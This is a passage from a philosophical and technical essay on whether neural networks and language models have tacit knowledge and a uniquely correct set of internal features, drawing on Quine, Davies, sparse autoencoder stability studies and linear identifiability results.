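The subtitle of Davies's paper asks whether a five percent difference can matter, and by his criterion it can. Suppose an injury makes a speaker lose the ability to understand all 100 sentences at once, and relearning "Fa" restores the other 99. If a single state combines names with predicates, the speaker lost that state and then regained it. If each predicate has its own state for this, the injury must have damaged at least ten states, and relearning "Fa" should not have repaired the ones for "G" to "O".

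Other differences between theories cannot be detected from causal evidence of this kind. A theory could put the rule for combining names and predicates in the name axioms instead, so that a sentence joining "a" to a predicate is true if and only if the predicate is true of John. This theory also has 20 axioms and uses one name axiom and one predicate axiom for every sentence. It therefore requires the same pattern of shared causes as the theory that puts the rule in the predicate axioms, and no pattern of learning, loss or revision could favor one over the other. Someone might propose a finer criterion, based on whether the name's state acts on the predicate's state or the reverse, but they would have to define "acts on" before looking for evidence.

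The constraint also doesn't determine content. Suppose, in the spirit of Quine's puzzles about reference, that "a" refers to John's shadow instead of John, and "F" is true of the shadows of bald people instead of bald people. Every sentence would still have the same truth condition, and every axiom would keep its place in the derivations.

The exclusive-or networks show what the mirror constraint settles and what it leaves open. In the counting network, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both reach the output through the hidden unit $h_1$, so forcing $h_1$ to zero changes both outputs from 1 to 0. In the other network, each of these inputs has its own hidden unit, so disabling one unit makes only one of the two outputs wrong. This single intervention reveals a difference between the networks like the one between the word-by-word speaker and the list-learner.

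But the constraint does not settle the dispute over "count" and "at least one". Both descriptions use one quantity whenever any input is on and a second only when both inputs are on, so the counting network mirrors both equally well.

### Evidence from speakers

Linguists cannot injure people to see which sentences they lose, but they have found other dispositions of the sort Quine asked for. *Psychological and Computational Models of Language Comprehension* (Pereplyotchik, 2011) reviews the evidence. In some early experiments, listeners heard short clicks during a sentence and tended to mishear them as falling between phrases. If "chase cats" is a unit and "dogs chase" is not, listeners should tend to hear a click just after "dogs". But phrases usually group words by meaning as well as by grammar, and many of these experiments didn't separate the two.

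Kathryn Bock and Helga Loebell separated sentence structure from meaning in a 1990 experiment. People read a sentence aloud, such as "IBM moved a bigger computer to the Sears store", and then described a picture of someone giving something to someone. They could say either "gave Oliver a toy" or "gave a toy to Oliver". They were more likely to use the second structure if they had just read a sentence with that structure, even though the sentence was about moving something to a place and had almost no words in common with their description. Pereplyotchik takes this as strong evidence that people mentally represent a sentence's structure independently of its meaning.

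Recordings of electrical activity in the brain support the same conclusion. When people read "The man admired Don's of sketch the landscape", a distinctive response appears about 125 milliseconds after the misplaced "of". When they read "The man admired Don's headache of the landscape", which is grammatical but absurd, a different response appears about 400 milliseconds after "headache". Researchers have found nearly the same pattern in dozens of studies, some with spoken German. Pereplyotchik also reports evidence that listeners search for wh-traces as they interpret a sentence. If that evidence holds up, it answers part of Botha's complaint that nobody could say how a trace in the mind differed from nothing.

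These experiments make Quine's question about "dogs chase" meaningful and perhaps answerable. But they are evidence about the structures that speakers build, and two grammars could assign the same structures by different rules. Pereplyotchik argues that speakers also represent rules, because every psychologically plausible model of comprehension that the paper surveys uses represented rules. This evidence is weaker, since someone could still design a plausible model that doesn't use them.

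### Grammars and programs

Chomsky's defenders often compared speakers to computers. A computer can store a grammar in its memory and consult it whenever it analyzes a sentence, so it doesn't seem mysterious that a grammar could guide a speaker who can't state it. Stabler (1983), in *How are grammars represented?*, agreed that such a machine was possible but found no support for the claim that people work this way.

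A machine can have a grammar in three senses, each stronger than the last. In the first, the machine satisfies the grammar, meaning that it pairs the same inputs and outputs as the grammar does. In the second, it also computes those pairs by running a particular program. In the third, it contains a representation of the grammar that controls its processing, as the instructions in a computer's memory control what the computer does. A mechanical calculator shows how a machine can follow a particular procedure without representing its rules. Devitt notes that it embodies the rules of arithmetic but doesn't represent them. Its wheels carry out a definite procedure, but it contains no list of instructions that someone could edit to make it subtract.

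Stabler considered three sources of evidence for the strongest claim, that a grammar governs people's processing in the way a program governs a programmed machine. These were people's ability to understand sentences, the formal properties that linguists had found in grammatical rules, and the way children acquire a language. He argued that none of them supports the claim. A system can have all of these abilities without explicitly representing the rules.

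Botha titled his commentary on the article *On a computational perspective without substance* (1983). This criticism would be unfair if it were about computers, because engineers can find the instructions stored in them. But nobody knew which states to look for in people, so distinguishing the three claims clarified what needed evidence but did not provide any.

A later exchange concerned how closely a grammar has to match the parser, the mechanism that analyzes sentences. Berwick and Weinberg (1985), in *The psychological relevance of transformational grammar*, replied to another article by Stabler. They call a theory "first level" if it specifies only which inputs the parser pairs with which outputs. They point out that real speakers don't fit a grammar exactly even at this level, since people understand some ungrammatical sentences and fail to understand some grammatical ones.

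Berwick and Weinberg held that a parser can match a grammar to different degrees, from applying the grammar's own rules to merely giving the same results. Their example is "The problem was solved". In Chomsky's theory, "the problem" starts out after the verb, as the object of "solved", and leaves a trace there when it moves to the front. They argued that a parser doesn't need to reconstruct the sentence's original form, because the trace records nearly everything useful about it. But a parser of this type that ignored the trace would lose track of what was solved, so the trace has a definite function, at least in their model.

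Stabler was puzzled that a grammar should match a parser, because he thought that linguists choose grammars for their simplicity and saw no reason to expect a mind to do the same. Berwick and Weinberg answered that linguists want simple grammars because children can learn them. Children hear sentences like "The man was talked about by the child", and they work out without correction that "The man was talked to Mary about by the child" is wrong. They could not learn a rule with a long list of special conditions from the examples they hear, so linguists replaced the complicated rule for such sentences with a very simple one and some general principles that they took to be innate.

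Not everyone who sympathizes with Chomsky sees simplicity this way. Ludlow thinks linguists demand simple theories because they prefer methods that take the least mental effort. If so, we may learn more about linguists than about speakers by finding the simplest grammar. And even if simple grammars are easier to learn, children might store what they learn in a different form for use in conversation. Berwick and Weinberg assumed that people use a single store of knowledge to learn, understand and speak, but they called this a working hypothesis and put the burden of proof on anyone who rejected it.

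### Tacit knowledge in language models

A language model can recite rules of English grammar, so it passes the part of Quine's test that native speakers fail. But it could have learned those statements from grammar books in its training data without using them to build its own sentences. Its ability to state a rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule guides it.

Before language models existed, philosophers were already debating whether neural networks have tacit knowledge. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a standard view on which a grammar can describe an idealized part of a network's behavior, but explicit or tacit knowledge of the grammar is not what makes the network behave that way. In Quine's terms, the grammar fits the network's behavior but does not guide it. In the same year, Davies also denied that networks of the usual kind have tacit knowledge.

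Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that Davies's account nevertheless allows language models to have it. The account sets three conditions:

- **Semantic description:** The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings.
- **Causal systematicity:** When several steps from input to output follow the same pattern of meaning, one mechanism must be responsible for all of them.
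- **Syntactic structure:** The inputs that follow the pattern must share some property that brings this mechanism into play.

Budding replies to Quine with causal systematicity, a form of the mirror constraint that applies to networks. In Budding's example, a network answers "Paris" to several differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. The network might use one mechanism for all these answers, or it might have memorized each question with its answer. Its answers could be the same either way, but changing the common mechanism would change all of them, while changing one memorized pair would change only one.

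Davies thought that networks failed on syntactic structure. The pattern of activation for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no property that all inputs about coffee share. Budding replies that inputs with similar meanings only need to end up close together, rather than share an identical property. Language models achieve this in their embedding layer, which turns each word into a list of numbers.

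Budding concedes more than necessary in this reply, and the standard of closeness it relies on is too loose. The embedding layer of a typical language model is a lookup table, so it gives the same token the same numbers in every sentence, and context affects only later layers. Inputs that share the word "coffee" may therefore meet even Davies's strict condition at the embedding layer. Inputs that share a meaning but no words do not, so for them Budding has to rely on closeness. But questions about the Eiffel Tower and questions about the Brandenburg Gate are also close together, since both are about famous landmarks. Unless someone fixes in advance how close is close enough, closeness won't determine which inputs ought to share a mechanism.

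For evidence of causal systematicity, Budding relies on 2022 work by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They scrambled the model's activations and restored them piece by piece to find which mattered most for recalling a fact. Then they rewrote some of the weights in a middle layer to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The change carried over to most paraphrases of the original prompt and left most unrelated facts alone. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to it.

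This resembles Evans's pattern of revision, in which a single change alters a family of sentences. Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary. The edits did not always carry over to paraphrases, and they sometimes affected unrelated facts. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing other places worked about as well as editing the place where the tracing method had located the fact. Budding concludes that the method may not reliably find the common mechanism, which might be spread over several layers.

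Hase's result also suggests a more serious doubt, which is that an edit to a network may create a common cause for answers that did not have one before. Similarly, if a list-learner has memorized a hundred sentences about the Eiffel Tower separately and a teacher says, "Whatever you have learned about where it is, it's in Rome," the learner's answers will all change together. Evans's pattern of learning is harder to produce in this way. If a model learns a new fact from one sentence in ordinary training and can then answer questions about it in quite different words, it cannot have memorized those answers one by one.

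## Whether a network has one correct set of internal features

Evans and Davies looked for a single state behind several abilities, which requires a way to tell what counts as a single state. In a neural network, the candidates include individual units, directions in the space of activations, and planes or larger subspaces spanned by several directions. Some choices among these candidates are arbitrary, and simple algebra shows which ones.

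### Changes to the weights that leave the function alone

Take a network with one hidden layer. Hidden unit $i$ has incoming weights $w_i$, a bias $b_i$ and an outgoing weight $v_i$, and the output is

$$\text{output}=\sum_i v_i\,\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

The order of terms in a sum makes no difference, so renumbering the units, along with their weights, doesn't change any output. A layer of three units has six possible orders, and a layer of 1,000 has more than $10^{2567}$.

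Units that turn negative totals into zero, known as ReLU units, also allow a change of scale. For any positive number $s$, $\max(0,sz)=s\max(0,z)$. If someone multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by $s$ and divides its outgoing weight by $s$, the two changes cancel:

$$\frac{v_i}{s}\,\max(0,\;s\,w_i\cdot x+s\,b_i)=v_i\,\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+b_i).$$

In the exclusive-or network, for example, we can multiply everything going into $h_1$ by 10 and divide what comes out by 10. With both inputs on, $h_1$ is now 20 instead of 2, and the output is $0.1\times 20-2\times 1=0$, as before.

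So there is no fact about which hidden unit is number one, and an activation of 20 can stand for "two inputs" as well as an activation of 2 can. Renumbering and rescaling don't change which inputs turn a unit on, the ratios among its activations (0 to 1 to 2, or 0 to 10 to 20), or what happens to the output when someone switches the unit off. These symmetries are compatible with Botha's requirement of unique identifiability, because "the unit that is on only when both inputs are on" picks out the same unit in every version. They don't help settle the dispute over whether the network counts, because no renumbering or rescaling of units turns $h_1$ into $h_1-h_2$.

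We can change a network's internals more freely, without changing its output, where no nonlinear function comes between two sets of weights. If $x$ is a list of activations that feeds directly into weights $W$, we can replace $x$ by $Ax$ and $W$ by $WA^{-1}$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix, and the result is still $Wx$. Language models allow a similar change because their layers pass information along in a running total, the residual stream, and no nonlinear function acts on its coordinates one at a time. With some adjustments for the way these models rescale the total, an engineer could rotate the whole residual stream, and every set of weights connected to it, without changing the model's output. A single coordinate of the residual stream is therefore a poor candidate for a feature.

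### More features than units

Hidden units that each apply their own nonlinear function are better candidates for a network's features, but they often respond to several unrelated things. A concept also need not have its own unit. Barez and colleagues trace this idea to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed how networks could distribute a concept over many units.

The usual explanation today is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) put it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a list $x$ of $n$ activations is a sum

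$$x=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j f_j,$$

where the $f_j$ are directions, one for each of $m$ features, and $m$ is much larger than $n$. The strengths $a_j$ are sparse, which means that nearly all of them are zero for any given input.

Two units are enough to hold three features in this way. Let the features point in directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1=(1,\,0),\qquad f_2=(-0.5,\;0.87),\qquad f_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

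A feature's reading is the sum of the activations multiplied, coordinate by coordinate, by the feature's direction. If only the first feature is on, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the two negative readings into zero, as they should be. But if all three features are on, their directions add up to (0, 0), the same as when none are on. So the scheme works only if features are rarely on together. Neither unit stands for one feature, since the first unit's activation changes whenever any of the three comes on.

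### How a sparse autoencoder proposes features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. It has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a long list $z$ of strengths, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

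Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature in the dictionary. In the standard version, training makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|.$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, so minimizing it makes the reconstruction more accurate. The second term is smaller when the reconstruction uses fewer features and uses them more weakly. The researchers choose the number $\lambda$, which sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Without the second term, any dictionary whose directions span the whole space could reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the choice among these dictionaries depends on sparsity.

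Using the change of scale from the previous section, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every $z_j$ and lengthening the columns of the decoder. Researchers prevent this by holding each column at length 1. A popular alternative, the TopK autoencoder, has no penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the others to zero.

Sparsity can also select the wrong units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each color and each shape, would use two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, would use one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, both descriptions reconstruct the activation equally well,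 but the sparsity penalty is $1+1=2$ for the first and $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ for the second. Training will therefore favor a "blue square" feature even though, by assumption, the network represents blue and square separately.

### The same activations, different dictionaries

If a sparse autoencoder finds the features that a network really has, it should find the same ones every time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the outputs of one layer over 8 billion tokens of text. Both autoencoders received the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which determines their starting weights.

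The order of features is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first matched features between the two dictionaries, using an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoders or decoders, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of features met this standard. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% did.

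Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a given dictionary still had no counterpart in any other. Some of these had clear interpretations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and another language model given this description could usually predict which passages would activate it. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages.

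Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features that the model truly uses. Their experiment only partly supports the second claim. As they explain, the loss has many local optima, settings that no small adjustment can improve, and different starting weights lead to different ones. If two runs produce different dictionaries, either at least one run missed something or several dictionaries are equally good, and the experiment doesn't show which. There might be a single correct dictionary that neither run found, which would make this a case of underdetermination rather than indeterminacy.

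The result also depends on the type of autoencoder. In 2024, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap when they used the standard penalty instead of TopK. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, so scale may not solve the problem.

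### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues studied disagreements between dictionaries of different sizes. Better searching would not remove these, because they come from the difference in size. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (nothing divides into smaller parts). They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model.

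One test for completeness involved inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some made the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already had similar features, so the same information was represented twice. Others made it better, which means they carried information the smaller dictionary had missed. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing like it.

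One test of whether features are atomic is to train a second autoencoder on the first one's dictionary, breaking each feature's direction into parts. This split a feature for Albert Einstein into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The parts of a rugby feature included references to Ireland and words starting with R. When GPT-4o mini, a small language model, was given only the descriptions of the parts and had to choose the original feature from five options, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

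The decomposition is good evidence that features in large dictionaries are often not atomic, but weaker evidence that the parts are the real units. The second autoencoder accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the directions it decomposed. Even a perfect decomposition would not show whether the network ever uses the whole as a unit. If a later layer reacts to the Einstein direction but not to German scientists in general, then Einstein is a unit for that layer, even if the direction can be split into parts.

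Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Dictionaries of different sizes can sometimes both be right. One might have a single feature for mathematical text while another has several for its branches, just as "it adds" and "it adds by carrying" are both true of a cash register. But in the blue square example, researchers disagree about which parts the network combines, and they could look for an answer by checking what later layers respond to.

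### Good scores for random networks

Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether its features have clear interpretations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this criterion on networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting networks. A language model then wrote a description of each feature and tried to use the description to identify the words that activated it.

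Random networks often scored close to trained ones, especially with the larger models. The scores fell to about chance only in a control where a word's embedding changed at random each time the word appeared. Random networks likely score well because the text itself contains sparse structure, which random weights largely preserve. If the inputs have the form $x=Dz$ with a sparse $z$, then any matrix $W$ maps them to $Wx=(WD)z$, which is a sum of different directions with the same sparse strengths.

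In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in random networks they mostly continued to respond to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from training. But a convincing description of a feature does not establish that the network learned it, since the feature might come from the text.

Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from directions they already knew. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and each autoencoder had a dictionary of 3,200 entries. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. A similar autoencoder, BatchTopK, recovered three of the 3,200, although its reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations. When some directions were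 much more common than others, as is likely in real networks, TopK recovered 43% and the three other types recovered 7 to 9%.

They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These did almost as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for clear interpretations and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to what the model knows. The comparison is a little less damaging than it sounds, because one version let each direction move until its cosine similarity to its starting point fell to 0.8, which leaves 36% of its squared length free to change in training. But the standard scores can't establish that a dictionary is the correct one if a partly random dictionary scores nearly as high.

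### When sparsity leaves one answer

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can point to a theorem that only one dictionary is possible under certain conditions. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt it from earlier mathematical work. A list of strengths is $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of them are nonzero. The theorem requires that different $k$-sparse lists give different activations, so if $Az=Az'$ for two such lists, then $z=z'$, where $A$ is the matrix of directions. The three directions at 120 degrees meet this condition when only one feature is on at a time. They don't meet it when two features can be on at once and strengths can be negative, because $f_1+f_2=-f_3$.

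Suppose that two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ both meet the condition and both reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations perfectly, using $k$-sparse lists. Then

$$A'=APD,$$

where $P$ reorders the features and $D$ rescales them. The only freedom left is the harmless kind that hidden units already have.

The conditions are hard to meet in real networks. A sample of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ activations guarantees the result, where $d$ is the size of the dictionary and $k$ is the number of features active at a time. This is 940,800 activations for 16 features with three active, and more than $10^{360}$ for 16,384 features with 64 active. Fewer may well be enough, and Song and colleagues came close to recovering a small artificial dictionary from 50,000. But real autoencoders never reconstruct activations perfectly, and nobody knows whether a language model's activations are exact sparse sums.

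Song and colleagues argue that researchers should measure consistency between runs and choose training methods that improve it. They chose settings for high consistency on Pythia 160M, and paired features from different runs of a TopK autoencoder had an average similarity of 0.80. Paulo and Belrose used a different measure to get their figure of 42% for the same model, so the two results don't conflict. An average of 0.80 can also include many poor matches, and in one comparison about 17% of the pairs had a similarity below 0.58.

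Agreement was highest for common features. Features active on fewer than 2.4 of every million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common ones. Pairs of features with similar directions also tended to have similar descriptions. So one reply to Paulo and Belrose is that different autoencoders learn the same common features and differ on the rare ones, which matter less often. But a rare feature could still be important to someone looking for rare behavior.

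Training runs can disagree with each other even when each is close to the truth, and they can agree on something false. When Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder 160 features to describe artificial data that had 80, the dictionaries matched the true directions well (0.95) but matched each other less well (0.77), because several learned features could stand in for one true feature and different runs learned different ones. Conversely, every run might learn "blue square" because doing so always lowers the loss, even if the network has no such feature. Agreement between runs shows that the training procedure has one solution, but it takes further evidence to show that this solution matches the network's own features.

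### Stable features and shared regions

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 with different seeds and recorded how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

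When Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of the stable features, both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions got much worse. Removing four times as many unstable features, to make up for how rarely these are active, had a much smaller effect. The unstable features were also more likely to respond to superficial properties of text, such as a particular string of letters. Training for longer reduced their number, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

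Stability also distinguished a trained network from one with random weights, which clear descriptions had failed to do. In a version of GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, even though many had convincing descriptions. This is the defenders' best evidence that stable features reflect something the network learned.

Better training methods help, at some cost. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of autoencoder with the same number of features and a similar number active at once:

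| Type of autoencoder | Variation explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

They also pooled the features from several runs, kept the ones that reappeared most, and briefly trained new dictionaries starting from those features. These dictionaries were more stable and reconstructed the activations almost as well as before.

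Other results from 2026 show that measured feature stability depends heavily on choices unrelated to the network. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at a time, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. It also found that researchers can predict fairly well from a single run which features will reappear in others, partly from how crowded a feature's neighborhood is. Studies also measure stability differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures, the strictest of which requires both encoders and decoders to agree, as Paulo and Belrose's did. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies and found that such differences make it hard to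 draw general conclusions.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that even the features that do not reappear from run to run together occupy nearly the same region of activation space each time. Each run divides that region into different individual features.

To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known directions. Eighty were spread throughout the space and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also recovered the plane, but divided it up differently each time, and a feature in it had about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

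In this experiment, there was a fact about which directions in the plane were the features, because the researchers had put 20 particular directions there. The autoencoders missed them, but another method, which grouped the activations that involved the plane, recovered some of them. So finding different features inside a shared region is compatible with there being one correct answer.

In other cases there may be no single correct set of features. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which a group of GPT-2's features reconstructed the names of the weekdays as points around a circle. A point on a circle needs two coordinates, and any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane can provide them. If the rest of the network uses only the position on the circle, no pair is more correct than another, just as there is no fact about which part of a ten-dollar bill paid for the oranges. The plane,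 the circle and the order of the days are still definite. If some later part of the network responds to one axis alone, perhaps to tell weekends from working days, there is a reason to single out that axis, and researchers can discover it.

### Representations fixed up to a linear map

A different line of research starts from a network's outputs instead of its activations. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Diederik Kingma proved the central result in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020). It covers models that assign probabilities in the way most language models do:

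$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $f(x)$ is the model's last internal state, and $g(y)$ is a list of weights for the possible next token $y$. Suppose that a second model, with $f'$ and $g'$, gives every token the same probability after every text. The proof compares each token with a fixed token $y_0$. Taking logarithms removes the sum at the bottom of the fraction, which leaves

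$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)=f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big).$$

If $f(x)$ has $n$ coordinates, pick $n$ tokens and stack their differences into matrices $L$ and $L'$, so that $Lf(x)=L'f'(x)$ for every text. If the tokens are diverse enough for both matrices to be invertible, then

$$f'(x)=A\,f(x),\qquad A=L'^{-1}L.$$

The two models' internal states therefore differ only by an invertible linear map, which is the same for every text. This result does not require the models to have similar weights or even the same architecture.

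The two researchers in the exclusive-or dispute disagreed about whether the hidden state represents "count" and "both" or "at least one" and "both". An invertible linear map converts one description into the other, so identifying the representation only up to such a map doesn't settle their disagreement. With both inputs on, for example, the hidden state $(h_1,h_2)$ is (2, 1). The map turns it into $(h_1-h_2,\,h_2)=(1,1)$. If the output weights change from (1, −2) to (1, −1), the output is still 0.

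More generally, a linear map preserves whether a linear probe can read a property from the states, because the probe's weights can change to compensate. It also preserves whether two differences between states are parallel. *All or None* (2024), by Emanuele Marconato and colleagues, gives the example of the steps from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest". The paper drops the theorem's requirement of diverse tokens and shows that, under suitable conditions, if one model has such a linear property, so does every model with the same probabilities. But a linear map does not preserve lengths, angles, distances or axes, so whether two features are perpendicular, or whether one state is closer to a second than to a third, is not a fact about the representation in this sense.

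A sparse autoencoder's loss depends on squared distance. If a linear map stretches one direction tenfold, errors in that direction count a hundred times as much, and training may devote more features to that direction. Two models with identical outputs could then yield different dictionaries.

Sparsity might single out one set of features, which the theorem alone does not do. If one model's states are exact sparse sums, $f(x)=Fz$, then the other model's states are $(AF)z$, with different directions but the same strengths. If the theorem that Song and colleagues use also applies, both models would have the same features up to order and scale. "Count" and "at least one" would then no longer be equally good candidates, since at most one of them could belong to the sparse description. This is the best mathematical argument that a network could have one correct set of features, but it requires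 the conditions of both theorems to hold.

Roeder's theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, and the two exclusive-or networks show why its condition on tokens matters. They don't meet the condition because each has two hidden units and only one output, which provides too few comparisons. No invertible map connects their hidden states, because the counting network has the same state for (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the other network has the same state for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The theorem also assumes that the probabilities match exactly. Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that models whose probabilities are very close, by a standard measure, can still have dissimilar representations.

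### Whether separately trained networks converge

Real networks never match exactly, so researchers have to test whether their representations agree. In one method, called stitching, they connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually with a small trained layer in between. Leask and colleagues explain that if the combination works nearly as well as the originals, this suggests that the two networks have similar internal representations. When the layer in between is linear, two networks can pass the test even if their representations differ by a linear transformation, which is much the same freedom that Roeder's theorem allows. The test therefore can't show whether the networks have the same features or only the same space in which to look for them.

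Minyoung Huh and colleagues went further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), proposing that as networks improve, their representations converge on a common model of the world. They gave pictures to vision networks and the matching captions to language models, then compared which items each network placed closest together. Better language models matched the vision networks more closely. But agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so they found a trend toward convergence from a low level. Their test requires more than the theorem guarantees, since a linear map can change which items are neighbors.

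There is also some evidence that individual features match across networks. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Junxuan Wang and others that found corresponding dictionary features in language models with different architectures. Heap and colleagues' results suggest using untrained networks as a control. Two untrained networks that read the same text will agree to some extent, because random weights preserve much of the structure of the input. Only agreement beyond that level is evidence that training leads different networks to the same features.

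## What an internal state represents

Even if researchers agree on a vehicle, such as a direction in the activations of one layer, and know exactly when it is active, several answers about what it represents may fit everything they have observed.

In Quine's best-known example of this problem, a linguist studying an unknown language hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "rabbit stage" (a brief slice of a rabbit's life) or "undetached rabbit part" (such as an ear still on the animal), because anyone who points at one of these points at the others too. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same". A rival who thinks "gavagai" means a rabbit part can translate "the same" as "part of the same rabbit" and make sense of every answer. Quine concluded that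 no fact settles which of these things the word refers to, a thesis known as the inscrutability of reference. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the example to argue that a chatbot's fluent English does not show that it shares our concepts.

In *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, Calvo Garzon (1999) distinguishes the inscrutability of reference from the indeterminacy of translation, which concerns whole sentences. Two linguists can agree about when it is right to say "Gavagai!" and still disagree about what the word refers to. Calvo Garzon argues that reference is inscrutable even if the mind is a neural network whose states we can measure. The philosopher Paul Churchland had hoped to translate between networks by comparing the distances among each network's activation patterns, but Calvo Garzon replies that more than one translation would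 still fit.

### Wolves and snow

Image classifiers have a more ordinary version of the problem. Rane and colleagues mention a classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. In a simplified version, the training set has 500 photos of wolves, all in snow, and 500 of huskies, all on grass. After training, a hidden unit $u$ is 1 for every wolf photo and 0 for every husky photo, and the network outputs "wolf" whenever $u$ is 1.

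Suppose the network receives a photo of a husky in snow, $u$ turns on, and the network outputs "wolf". If $u$ represents wolves, it is wrong. If it represents snow, it is right, and the mistake comes in the step from snow to "wolf". It is also right if it represents "a wolf, or a husky in snow". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because of the "or". If a state represents whatever turns it on, then anything that seems to turn it on by mistake is part of what it represents, and the state can never misrepresent anything.

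One answer is that a state represents what it carries information about. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines this as mutual information, which is how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about a property $Z$:

$$I(u;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid u).$$

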